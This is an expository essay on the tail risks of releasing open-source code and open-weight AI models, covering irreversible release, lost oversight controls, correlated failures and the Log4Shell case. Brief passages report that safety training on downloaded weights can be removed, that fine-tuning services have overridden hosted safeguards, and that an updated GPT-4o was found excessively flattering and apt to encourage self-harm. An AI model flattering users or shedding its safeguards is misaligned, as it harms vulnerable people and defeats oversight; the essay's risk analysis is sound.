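# Tail risks of releasing open-source software and AI models, and why their harms are hard to foresee

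## What developers give up when they release software openly

Software is open-source when anyone may read, use, change and share its source code (the text programmers write) for any purpose. An AI model is open-weight when anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters, called weights. Programmers have shared code openly for decades, and almost all software now contains some of it. *Avoiding the success trap* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which the company Synopsys found open-source code in 97 percent of the codebases it examined. AI developers began releasing their models openly later, often for the same reasons.

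Release means making the code or the weights publicly downloadable, and nobody can undo it. Most releases do little or no harm, but a few could hurt a great many people, and the developer is usually in a poor position to know which ones. Tail risk is the part of a risk that comes from unlikely outcomes with very large losses.

### What an open licence allows

The usual standard for open-source software comes from a non-profit, the Open Source Initiative, whose *Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) lists ten conditions for a licence. Anyone must be free to sell the software or give it away as part of a larger package without paying a royalty, and anyone must be free to modify it. The licence may not exclude any person, group or kind of use; the Initiative's examples of uses are business and genetic research. Everyone who receives a copy gets the same rights without needing a further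 agreement with the developer.

Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, thinks licence clauses that forbid uses the developer is uneasy about are both useless and wrong. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, he argues that a state that practises torture will ignore a licence that forbids it, and that enforcing the licence would mean going to that same state's courts. If every author banned the uses they disliked, anyone assembling a system from hundreds of components would have to check hundreds of licences before starting a task. In his view, developers can influence how their software is used only by choosing which features to write.

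Forking a project means copying it and developing the copy separately. Anyone can fork an open project without permission, and anyone who downloads it has a copy that no website can delete. Even the owner of a private project can't recall every copy. According to the GitHub help page *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility?*, removing someone's access to a private project deletes that person's fork on the code-hosting site, but not the copies on their own computer. A public project has no list of permitted readers, so its owner can't revoke access in this way.

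Copies also spread inside other programs. A dependency is software that another program needs to run. Programmers call the dependency "upstream" and the programs that use it "downstream". Since dependencies have dependencies of their own, the people who build a program often don't know everything that is in it. Few people had heard of left-pad, a tiny package that adds characters to the left of a piece of text, until its author deleted it from a public registry in 2016. Scott and colleagues recount that websites across the world briefly broke as a result. Withdrawing code stops new downloads, which sometimes harms the people who relied on them, but it doesn't remove the copies already in circulation.

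### How weights differ from source code

A model's weights are a very large set of numbers. The larger of the two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025 has about 117 billion of them, stored in a 61-gigabyte file. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it runs on a single high-end graphics processor, and the smaller model needs as little as 16 gigabytes of memory.

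Nobody can read the numbers that make up a model the way a programmer reads code. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts language models with Linux, the open-source operating system. People wrote the core of Linux, others can study it, and anyone can reliably rebuild the running program from the source. A language model acquires its behaviour during training, often in ways that its makers can neither predict nor explain, and even they have trouble repeating the process. Because there is no line of source code to delete, someone who finds a bad behaviour in a model generally has to train the model further and then test whether the behaviour has gone.

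Developers also have less of the control Stallman describes when they release an AI model. A text editor's developer decides on each feature, but a model's developer chooses data and a training method and then finds out what the model can do. Many of its abilities are equally useful for good and bad ends. For example, a model that finds software flaws for someone to fix can also find them for someone to attack.

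Most open-weight models are not strictly open source. The Open Source Initiative applies that term only to AI systems released with their training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. When its volunteers checked several models, Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit research groups, passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. These distinctions matter a good deal to researchers but much less to a developer's control over a released model, since a file with a restrictive licence is as easy to copy as one without.

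### The controls that end at release

The main alternative to release is a hosted service. The software stays on machines under the developer's control, and users send requests to it through a website or an API (an interface through which other programs can send requests). Because every request arrives at those machines, the developer can do the following, roughly in the order in which trouble would unfold:

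1. Decide who gets in. The developer can ask users who they are, start with a few vetted ones, and cap how many requests each may send.
2. Watch what they do, scan for signs of misuse, and trace a suspicious pattern back to an account.
3. Block a harmful request or answer with a filter that sits outside the model, and ban the user.
4. Strengthen the safeguards when somebody finds a way round them.
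5. Replace the software for every user at once, with a newer version or an older one.
6. Switch it off.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers of closed models can detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses appear, control access and withdraw a model. Developers can't apply these measures to downloaded copies. Once a developer releases the weights, AISI wrote, "these options are lost permanently". AISI was particularly concerned about skill at cyberattacks, in which it put the best open models only 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones.

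Developers can release some safeguards with a model's weights, but these are not secure. Anyone running the model can leave off the filters published with it. Developers can also train the model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often reverse such training easily.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found the new version excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). OpenAI restored the previous version. Four months later it released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month by the time Casper and colleagues wrote. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch, but it could not have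 withdrawn the copies already downloaded. OpenAI warned in the model card that determined attackers could retrain the models for harm, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access.

Companies that favour open release describe the situation similarly. The Chinese developer Z.AI, which publishes the weights of its GLM models, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with the safety organisation Concordia AI (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026). The framework concedes that many standard safety procedures fail for open weights because they assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public. Z.AI's agreement is more credible because it has commercial reasons to play the problem down.

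Developers of hosted models also lack full control. Tse and colleagues point out that customers have overridden hosted models' safeguards through the fine-tuning services that the companies sell (fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples), and that providers see only a small part of what their users go on to do. Open models remain under a little control, because sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, can take them down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts, this is a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers. Removal does not stop a motivated wrongdoer who has kept a copy or can find one elsewhere.

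Users gain much of what the developer loses. According to AISI, the benefits of open weights include being able to run a model without sending data to the provider, and having a dependable base that the provider cannot alter or retire. A hospital that has built its record-keeping around a model does not want a company in another country to be able to change it overnight. Criminals benefit from the same permanence, and no licence or technical measure has yet reliably denied it to them while preserving it for users like the hospital.

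### Patches that nobody has to install

One advantage of ordinary open-source code is that people can usually repair it. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, an exploit is a working method of using it, and a patch is a change that removes it. Scott and colleagues insist that open code is no less secure than proprietary code, and that public review should, in theory, make it easier to secure. When someone reports a vulnerability, the maintainers (the people who look after a project) can patch the source, sometimes within hours.

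Once a patch is released, everyone downstream has to learn of it, put the new version into their own product and pass it on, and then each organisation that runs the product has to install it. The US standards institute, NIST (2022), observed that many organisations "cannot or do not adequately patch", although attackers are widely known to target unpatched software. In December 2021 a severe vulnerability came to light in log4j, an open-source component that programs use to record their activity. Scott and colleagues cite a study by the security company Qualys that found some 30 percent of log4j installations still unpatched in March 2022, after three months of alarm and a congressional hearing. Patching was difficult partly because about 60 percent of uses were indirect, with log4j included through another dependency.

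The maintainers could not have forced users to update, because publishing code gives developers no access to other people's systems. Open-source licences also supply code "as is", which relieves developers of responsibility for how it performs. Developers of open-weight models are in the same position, and their models are harder to repair. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, note that developers cannot undo a release if serious harm appears, or ensure that users adopt a corrected version.

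### Faults and misuse

Released software does harm in two ways. It can contain a fault that affects the many people who rely on it, as with log4j, or someone can use working software to hurt others, as when a person retrains an open model to help with cyberattacks. Seger and colleagues divide the risks of open models this way, into malicious use and the spread of unresolved flaws, and Tse and colleagues divide them into misuse and accidents.

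Developers who release software openly lose the power to update other people's copies. They can still fix faults, though slowly and incompletely, but they have almost no remedy for misuse. Attackers may be involved in both, since people deliberately broke into systems through the fault in log4j. A patch for log4j protects every system whose owner installs it, and owners want to be safe, so the problem is that some install it late or don't know they need it. With misuse there may be nothing to patch, because the software does what its user wants, and that user has a reason to refuse a safer version.

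A fault becomes more dangerous as more people depend on the code, so a project's success adds to the risk. The harm from misuse depends instead on how much damage one user can do with the tool, so a model with a few hundred downloads could pose a greater misuse risk than one with millions.

With AI models, an accidental fault can make later misuse easier. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's safety training. A company that adapts an open model to answer customers' questions could therefore weaken the model's refusals without meaning to or noticing.

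### What makes a risk a tail risk

Suppose open-source project A causes small failures that cost its users $100,000 every year. Project B causes no loss in a normal year, but each year there is a 1-in-50 chance of a disaster that costs its users $5 million. The expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. For A that is 1 × $100,000 a year, and for B it is 1/50 × $5,000,000, which is also $100,000.

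The two projects are equally harmful on average, but their records will probably look very different. After twenty years, A has cost its users $2 million. If each year's chance is independent of the others, the probability that B has cost its users nothing is 0.98^20, or about 67 percent, so about two times out of three, someone who compared the records would conclude that B was the safe one.

Losses above $1 million account for all of B's expected loss and none of A's. A's maintainers hear about failures every year and can correct them as they go, while B's may get no warning before a disaster. If B were a hosted service, its developer could switch it off that afternoon to prevent a repeat, but copies of a public download would keep running.

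The example is also easier than a real decision because it gives the odds and the size of the disaster, while a developer about to publish something new knows neither.

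## Why benefits are seen before harms

Developers usually know far more about a release's benefits than its harms, because they built the software to provide those benefits. The harms tend to depend on what strangers do with the software, to come later, and to fall on people who have no contact with the project. Developers also have less reason to look for harms than for benefits.

### Why harm takes more steps than benefit

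Suppose a programmer publishes a tool that copies a person's voice from a short recording, so that patients who are losing their speech can keep their own voice. For the tool to do good after release, a patient only has to install it and have it work. The programmer made it with such patients in mind, and will probably hear from others who like the result.

Now suppose that criminals use the same tool to empty thousands of bank accounts. Several things have to come together first:

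1. Someone has to think of using the tool for fraud, and be willing to do it.
2. They need recordings of many account holders, perhaps from videos those people posted online.
3. They need software that places calls in bulk, which somebody else wrote for another purpose.
4. A bank has to accept a voice as proof of identity, a decision its managers might take years after the tool came out.

The programmer controls none of this and can observe little of it. If each step has a 1-in-10 chance and the steps are independent, the whole sequence has a 1-in-10,000 chance, which most people would ignore. But there may be hundreds of other routes to a disaster, through blackmail, forged evidence or something no one has thought of. With 300 independent routes, each as unlikely as the bank fraud, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 1 − 0.9999^300, or about 3 percent. A programmer who thought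 of ten routes and added up their chances would get 0.1 percent, which is too low by a factor of about thirty even though all ten estimates were correct.

The numbers are invented, and assuming that the steps are independent probably understates the risk. A criminal who already has the tool and the recordings will look for a bank with weak checks, so the later steps become much more likely once the early ones have happened. On the other hand, many routes share a step, and a bank that stops accepting voices as passwords blocks several of them at once.

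After a release, developers hear more about a program's benefits than its harms. People who like the program request features and report bugs, but people harmed by it may never learn which program was involved. For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 members of an open-source project for making deepfakes, videos that put one person's face on another person's body. One of the project's leaders sometimes learned from crash logs that people were using the software for pornography. He tried not to read those details, because he wanted the logs for fixing crashes. Another leader remarked that people who use the software this way don't tell the project about it. The women whose faces they use don't tell the project either, and they send no crash logs because they don't use the software.

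Environmental policy shows much the same pattern. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, an innovation's benefits tend to be expected, concrete and immediate, and to go to particular people, while its harms tend to be unexpected, diffuse and delayed, and to fall on everyone. There are many exceptions. For example, if a new version of a program deletes its users' files, the developer will hear about it within hours. Such harms are the easiest to fix because the people who suffer them are the people who write to the developer.

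### Merton's obstacles

In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton asked why deliberate actions so often have consequences nobody anticipated. *Unintended by Design* (Parvin and Pollock, 2020) summarises his answer as three obstacles: ignorance, error, and what Merton called "the imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that people want the result they foresee so much that they don't consider any other.

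People sometimes fail to foresee a harm through no fault of their own. Manufacturers had been selling chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for years before the chemists Molina and Rowland discovered, in the 1970s, that chlorine from these gases depletes the ozone layer. Since nobody knew the mechanism, a more conscientious manufacturer would probably have missed the harm too. Similarly, the programmer with the voice tool has little way of knowing what security policy a bank will adopt in the future.

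One of the errors Merton describes is assuming that whatever worked before will work again. A developer who has published new versions for ten years without trouble may take that record as proof of safety, but a project with a small yearly chance of disaster would probably have the same record.

The obstacles need different remedies. Research or waiting can reduce ignorance, and an outside reviewer can catch an error. Neither helps much when a developer has a deadline next week and would rather not know about possible harms. That developer needs a different incentive, or someone else has to decide whether to release.

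### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described a related problem in 1980. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his argument that while a technology is young enough to control, people don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908 people could still have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not have predicted the air pollution cars would cause. Scientists did not work out how exhaust fumes produced the smog over Los Angeles until the 1950s, by which time millions of people had arranged their lives around driving.

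Open release makes Collingridge's dilemma worse. Cars became hard to control over decades, as people built roads, suburbs and businesses that needed them, but a developer loses control of openly released software on the day of release, often before anyone outside the project has used it. The developer's last chance to hold it back therefore comes when there is the least evidence about its effects. Other people can still act afterwards, as when banks stop using voice checks or legislators ban a use, though Collingridge described such late control as costly and slow.

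He also proposed several ways of coping. According to Genus and Stirling, these include keeping other technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes, and limiting how far a society comes to depend on any one technology. They add that decision-makers who know little about a new technology may still know a good deal about similar decisions in the past. In software, for example, nobody knows which flaws a new package contains, but there are decades of records of flaws found in other packages.

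*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that industrial democracies have managed many new technologies quite well despite the dilemma, for reasons that vary from case to case. A new kind of engine may emit the same pollutants as the old kind, in which case regulators already know what to measure. Nuclear power and civil aviation are harder to manage, since their worst accidents are rare and have complicated causes. But a fairly small number of competent organisations run these systems, and they have built in several layers of protection, so one failure seldom becomes a catastrophe. The article counts both as successes, but concedes that a few decades with few deaths may be too short a record to show that a risk of rare catastrophe is under control.

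According to the article, control has gone worst where a technology does harm in a newly discovered way, where the harm depends on how people choose to use a versatile tool, or where the technology is hard to define, as with artificial intelligence. An open-weight model is also a versatile tool, and it lacks most of what made nuclear power manageable. Nobody has a list of the people running copies, and no inspector can visit them all. Faults in ordinary open-source code are more familiar, because programmers keep making the same sorts of mistakes and know what to look for.

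Even when regulators succeed, they often act late. For example, they let millions of polluting cars onto the road and made cars cleaner only later. As the article points out, this approach works only if the damage builds gradually and nature can recover from it. It is poorly suited to sudden losses caused by software that nobody can recall.

### What researchers write about harm

Most of the direct evidence on whether people who build software think about its harms beforehand comes from academic computer science, where researchers routinely publish code and models with their papers. In 2020 NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact and told authors to cover both positive and negative outcomes.

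*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words long and used synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Synonyms of "strength" appeared about twice as often as synonyms of "limitation", at 1.3 times against 0.6. About 10 percent of papers opted out, typically with a line such as "Not applicable".

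That is a fairly mild lean towards the positive, and it is hard to interpret. The conference had told authors to discuss negative outcomes, so even someone with no interest in the subject would have written a few negative words. The count also missed benefits described without a synonym of "positive", such as a statement that a method could help hospitals. Ashurst and colleagues call the counts a crude proxy. Authors may also have foreseen harms and left them out, since a researcher has little to gain from advertising the dangers of a paper under review. Above all, the counts don't compare the statements with what later happened, so they can't measure foresight.

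The opt-outs are less alarming given that the conference allowed very theoretical papers to omit the discussion. A quarter of theory papers did so, compared with 2 percent of applications papers. Lack of effort seems a bigger problem. Ashurst and colleagues cite a small survey in which the great majority of authors had spent less than two hours on the statement, and nearly half had spent less than one. By contrast, OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 included a 4,337-word statement that discussed misuse in detail. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on analyzing the model's effects, and few academic teams have people who can do that.

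Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of the same statements closely for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. Some authors left out negative effects, and some denied that there were any. Others described the benefits at length and added a short warning near the end, such as that any method of this type could have military uses. A warning that vague would fit almost any paper in the field and gives readers nothing to act on.

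Some authors argued that their method only improved on existing ones and so was unlikely to make misuse easier. This can be a good argument, because a release should be judged by the risk it adds. But the same argument can be made for every small improvement, and a long series of them can turn a clumsy tool into a dangerous one even if no single improvement adds much risk.

In 17 of the 300 statements, authors wrote that their work would make a technology available to more people, and nearly all of them presented this only as a benefit. Nanayakkara and colleagues identify one partial exception, a paper whose authors observed that a tool that lets more people create images also lets more people create harmful ones. Easier access enables harmful and harmless uses for the same reason, so an author who has foreseen the benefit already knows most of what is needed to foresee the harm.

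In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that includes a question about whether authors have discussed potential negative effects on society.

### What researchers say when asked

Interviews can reveal what people leave out of published statements. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists working on applied projects at North American research universities. All 20 said researchers ought to consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so unless a grant application, an ethics form or a conference required it. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on the question, and four said they spent none.

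Lack of experience doesn't explain this, since 18 of the 20 researchers had already seen their own work have unintended consequences. One had posted a prototype demo, expecting the usual handful of visitors, and received more than a million hostile inputs from people who wanted to see what it would do. The researcher spent nights fixing the system and answering critics on Twitter, and eventually published a disclaimer.

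The interviews suggest why possible harms get so little attention. Several researchers relied on their university's ethics board, but US rules for these boards cover risks to study participants and exclude effects on society at large. Others reasoned that work meant to do good was unlikely to do harm. One language researcher thought anyone who wanted to mass-produce fake news would have picked a different model. Many considered their research too preliminary to worry about, but none of them could say at what stage that would change. Students assumed their supervisors would spot any problem, while some professors assumed students had learned to do so in their ethics courses.

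Twenty people is a small sample, and industrial laboratories may do better or worse. The pattern is still believable, because most of these researchers were admitting that they didn't do something they thought they should.

The researchers asked for checklists and collections of past mistakes. Roughly similar tools already exist, and Do and colleagues mention cards that prompt designers to consider who else a product might affect, and exercises in which designers write fiction about a future where people use it. They also note that people have often assumed these methods work, and that testing them may be difficult. Counting the harms a group lists with and without the cards is easy, but judging whether the group listed the right ones is much harder, and for rare harms it could take decades.

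A longer list can still help. If the voice programmer thinks of thirty routes to disaster instead of ten, 270 of the 300 are still missing, but the programmer may notice that most of the thirty need a convincing copy of a stranger's voice. The programmer could then add a check that requires each new speaker to read a random sentence aloud. This would also hinder many of the routes the programmer missed, at least until somebody removed the check from their copy of the tool. Large AI developers now go further and pay people to attack a model before its release.

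### What developers gain and what they risk

The deepfake project's members kept improving their software even though they knew people used it to make pornography without the consent of the people shown. A 2019 study that Widder and colleagues cite found that 96 percent of deepfakes online were pornography of this kind. The members condemned this use in a public statement, banned people who asked for help with it, and told the interviewers why they continued to work on the software.

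The project's leaders said that its licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), left them with very little control over how people used the software. Widder and colleagues note that the project had chosen to be open-source. Leaders had considered a filter to block pornographic images but decided against it because anyone could remove it from a copy. They also feared that users would move to a fork with no rules. One participant thought a restriction would still stop a lot of people, because those who make pornographic videos mostly want the result and have no interest in how the program works. That seems right, since someone who can't program would be unable to remove a filter that a skilled programmer could remove in an afternoon.

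Members also said deepfakes were coming whether or not they took part. Each may have been right, given how many rival projects there were. But if contributors to every project reason this way, the technology improves quickly and nobody feels responsible for it. Other members compared the software to paint or Photoshop and said blame belonged to the user.

Concern for their reputation did change the leaders' behaviour. After Google removed the project from its search results and GitHub put its page behind a login, the leaders adopted a code of conduct, cleared pornographic images out of old discussions and wrote public statements about acceptable use. One leader said he wouldn't feel particularly bad about a misuse in itself, but would mind if something went viral with the project's name on it. Reputation therefore restrains developers mainly when people can trace a harm back to them.

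Developers benefit personally from publishing their work. Open-source contributors gain status from it, and employers treat it as evidence of skill. Members of one deepfake project posted their best videos to attract paying clients. These benefits start on the day of release and go to the developer, who bears hardly any of the harm.

All this evidence comes from 11 people in one project, which Widder and colleagues chose because it had taken a public stand on ethics. Its members were probably more scrupulous than most people in their field. A rival project, for example, linked to a pornographic website for technical support.

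### Licences and liability

The law gives developers little financial reason to search for rare harms. The "as is" terms of open-source licences generally exclude liability for damage as far as the law permits, and the GPL puts the whole risk of the program's quality and performance on the user. This is reasonable for volunteers, who would otherwise risk their savings on code they give away. But victims who never used the software are not parties to the licence. Governments don't usually step in early either. Andrews observes in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that legislators and officials often want evidence of harm before they act, and that buyers may ignore effects on third parties.

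The European Union adopted two laws in 2024 that change this, although much more for companies than for volunteers. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products that contain software to design them securely and deal with vulnerabilities. Since September 2026 they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, and most other duties start in December 2027. The Act exempts people who publish open-source code outside any commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such code into a product must take due care in choosing it and tell the maintainers about any vulnerability it finds in the code. Foundations and similar bodies that give lasting support to open-source projects meant for commercial use count as "open-source software stewards". They must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but the authorities can't fine them.

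The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. People can claim compensation if defective software injures them or destroys their private property or data, without proving that the maker was careless. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but not open-source software developed or supplied non-commercially. If a company puts a volunteer's code into a product and a defect in that code hurts someone, the company may be liable, but the volunteer is not.

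These laws put the cost on businesses that profit from the code and can afford to test it, which seems sensible. But they deal mainly with faults, and a deepfake program that does what its user asks isn't obviously defective. Neither is a language model that helps a burglar. It is less clear how the laws apply to a company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to a paid service, since it may well be acting commercially. The laws barely change the legal incentives for a hobbyist with a dangerous idea.

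### Harms that somebody did foresee

Parvin and Pollock would object to much of the talk about unforeseeable harm. They describe a conversation, based on several real ones, in which a "smart cities" enthusiast wants one central system to control a city's traffic so that ambulances can get through. A colleague points out that the system would allow mass surveillance, and that a hacker or a breakdown could paralyse the whole city, whereas faults now stay local. The enthusiast agrees that there are always unintended consequences and treats that as the end of the discussion.

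Parvin and Pollock argue that people use "unintended" as though it meant "unanticipated". Suppose someone's colleague warns him about the consequences of a system that a city might build. He doesn't intend those consequences, but if the city builds the system, he can't later claim that nobody knew. Parvin and Pollock argue that the phrase "unintended consequences" lets designers acknowledge a problem and leave it to somebody else, usually policymakers. They add that designers seem quite ready to take credit when an unintended consequence turns out well.

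This fits the deepfake project closely, and open source in general. *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (Widder, Stack Overflow, 2022) quotes the Open Source Initiative's acknowledgment that "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too." The people who wrote the rules of open source foresaw misuse and accepted it for the sake of the benefits.

It is much easier to foresee that some misuse will happen than to foresee which release will lead to a disaster. Somebody has predicted almost any harm from almost any new technology, and people remember the predictions that came true. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes some that didn't. In the 1970s some biologists feared that organisms with spliced DNA would spread out of control, and a few experts later thought that new particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Researchers assessed the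 risks and went ahead, and nothing terrible happened. The article notes that this may have been good judgement or luck. A developer who abandoned every project that drew a warning would release almost nothing.

The kind of warning a developer had therefore matters. When a harm is already common and its victims are easy to identify, as with deepfake pornography, Parvin and Pollock are right, and the developer has no excuse for surprise. A warning about a catastrophe that has never occurred is harder to use, because it comes with dozens of others and nobody can say how likely each one is. Even then, a developer can ask the people who would be harmed what they think. This takes little effort, but few of the researchers in these studies seem to have done it.

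### Benefits that nobody planned

Benefits can also surprise developers, and some of the surprises are enormous. The best-known estimate of open-source software's value comes from Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, three economists at Harvard Business School (main results quoted in Willison, 2024). They estimate that rewriting the most widely used open-source software from scratch would cost about $4.15 billion, but that it is worth about $8.8 trillion to the firms that use it. Without it, firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now. Five percent of the developers created 96 percent of the value to users, on average roughly 450 times as much per person as the other developers.

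The second figure is about 2,100 times the first because the economists asked what it would cost if every firm that uses a piece of open-source software had to write its own replacement. Many firms would instead share the work, buy a commercial product or do without, so $8.8 trillion probably overestimates what the world would lose. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) notes that the method is based on lines of code and leaves out maintenance and all work other than programming. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, calls the $8.8 trillion study fundamentally flawed and points out that the Linux Foundation, which promotes open source, sponsored it. Even a tenth of the total would be very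 large, and the concentration among a few developers doesn't depend on the total.

Developers fail to foresee some of the benefits of a release, as well as some of the harms. Someone who writes a small component for a personal project can't know that half the world's websites will end up using it. If a few projects produce most of the value, a rule against releasing anything with an imaginable misuse would sooner or later block one of them. Nobody would notice the loss, because people never see the good that unreleased software would have done, though they do find out about some of the harm that released software causes.

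Still, large unplanned benefits are easier to respond to than large unplanned harms. They grow as people choose to adopt the software, and those people have good reason to tell its developer, who can then put more work into it. A developer who withholds a tool can also release it later, but the delay can deprive some users of the whole benefit. For example, a patient who loses the ability to speak in winter can't record their voice for a speech tool released in spring.

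## How one fault in shared code becomes many losses at once

Faults in unrelated programs tend to occur at different times, so most users have no trouble in a given year. A fault in code that all the programs share can affect all their users in the same week. Statisticians describe failures that tend to happen together as correlated.

### A thousand companies and one component

Suppose a thousand companies each run their own program, and each program has a 1-in-100 chance per year of a failure that costs its owner $1 million. If the failures are independent, about ten companies have a failure in a typical year, for a total loss of about $10 million. In at least 99 years out of 100, the total is no more than $18 million. An insurer with $30 million in reserve could safely cover all thousand companies.

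Now suppose the companies all build on the same free component, and only a fault in that component can hurt them. The chance of such a fault is again 1 in 100 per year, and it costs every company $1 million. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but in 99 years out of 100 nobody loses anything, and in the remaining year the companies lose $1 billion. Insuring more companies doesn't spread the risk, because the same fault hits all of them at once.

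This comparison leaves out an advantage of sharing. A component with a thousand users probably gets more testing than each of a thousand companies would give its own version, so it might be, say, a tenth as likely to fail.

| Arrangement | Expected loss per year | Chance of a year with no loss | Loss in a very bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate programs | $10 million | Under 0.01% | About $18 million |
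| One shared component, equally reliable | $10 million | 99% | $1 billion |
| One shared component, ten times as reliable | $1 million | 99.9% | $1 billion |

A company that considers only its own risk should choose the well-tested component, which cuts its expected loss by nine tenths. But if all thousand companies choose it, they could together lose a billion dollars in one year, which practically never happens when they use separate programs.

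The real cost of such a year could be even higher. A company whose systems fail on an ordinary day can hire outside experts to repair them, but if a thousand companies fail on the same day, they compete for the same experts and most have to wait. However, companies are less likely to all fail together because they run different versions of a component, and some never switch on the feature that contains the flaw.

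### Shared maintainers

Programs can depend on the same people as well as the same code, since one volunteer often maintains several components. Schueller and Wachs (2022), in *Modeling Interconnected Social and Technical Risks in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, studied both kinds of dependence among libraries (packages of reusable code) for the programming language Rust. They found that only 59 people accounted for the most active developers of the 100 most downloaded libraries.

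Their model gives each library a chance of failure

F = 1 − √(c × d)

where c is the share of the library's recent work that came from developers who are still active, and d is the share of its dependencies that still function. If a library loses half its developers, measured by work done, and a third of its dependencies, F is 1 − √(1/2 × 2/3), or about 42 percent. Because the formula multiplies c by d, a library with no developers left is certain to fail even if all its dependencies are healthy.

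Schueller and Wachs remove one developer at a time and calculate how the failures spread. In their small example, a developer does all the work on library 1 and a quarter of the work on library 2. Libraries 2 and 4 depend only on library 1, while library 3 depends on libraries 2 and 4. When the developer leaves, library 1 fails immediately, and library 2 drops to √(3/4), or about 87 percent of full function. In the next round, libraries 2 and 4 fail because library 1 has failed. Library 3 fails a round later, although the developer never worked on it.

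They then ran the calculation for everyone who had contributed to a Rust library in 2021, weighting each library by its downloads. Ten contributors accounted for 43 percent of the total risk. The rank correlation between a library's importance in the model and its GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, was only 0.42. Several of the ten most important libraries were not in the top hundred by the number of other libraries that depend on them. A company that sponsors the projects its programmers have heard of will therefore probably miss some of those that most need help. In the simulations, adding developers to the riskiest libraries reduced the total risk more than adding them to popular ones.

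The model makes failure look more sudden than it usually is. After a maintainer quits, code normally keeps running until something around it changes or somebody finds a flaw, and other programmers can fork it in the meantime. The 43 percent therefore measures how concentrated the risk is, not how likely a collapse is. Dependence on a few people is common, though. Schueller and Wachs cite a study of 133 popular GitHub projects, nearly two thirds of which would have been in serious trouble if one or two particular people had left.

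### Log4Shell

The flaw in log4j that became public in December 2021, nicknamed Log4Shell, put a large part of the world's organisations in the same position as the thousand companies. It was the first case for the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government had just set up to investigate major cyber incidents. The board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) traces the flaw to July 2013, when someone outside the project submitted code for a new feature and the volunteers who maintained log4j accepted it.

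The records that log4j keeps often include text that strangers type, such as the name someone enters on a login page. With the new feature, log4j treated certain text as instructions to fetch something from another computer. An attacker without a password could type such text and make the program download and run the attacker's own code. Analysts at NIST rated the flaw's severity 10 out of 10. The Board concluded that a security expert who looked closely at the feature in 2013 could have spotted the danger, but that the volunteers lacked the resources for such a review.

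An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reported the flaw on 24 November 2021 to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind log4j. The volunteers worked on the fix in public, as open projects often do, and had a test version ready on 6 December. Three days later a Chinese security company posted a partly redacted picture of an exploit. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that someone had discovered the flaw from the test version, but couldn't confirm this. Apache released the official fix on 10 December, earlier than planned. Within days the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 exploit attempts per second, although some of this traffic came from security researchers scanning for vulnerable systems.

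Nobody had a list of log4j's users, and many organisations didn't know which of their systems contained it. Some kept formal inventories of the components in their software, but the Board heard of none that had used one to find log4j. Researchers discovered more flaws in the same code before the end of the month, so teams that had worked through a weekend to install the first fix had to install two more. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on the response, about a year's work for 16 people.

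The Board learned of no significant attacks on organisations, including those that run critical infrastructure such as power and water, though it had expected to find serious harm because the flaw was so common and easy to exploit. Criminals did use the flaw to spread ransomware and to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines, and researchers saw government-backed hackers using it too. But the Board had trouble finding good data, because many organisations didn't record whether anyone had exploited log4j and most reporting was voluntary. The Board still called the flaw an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

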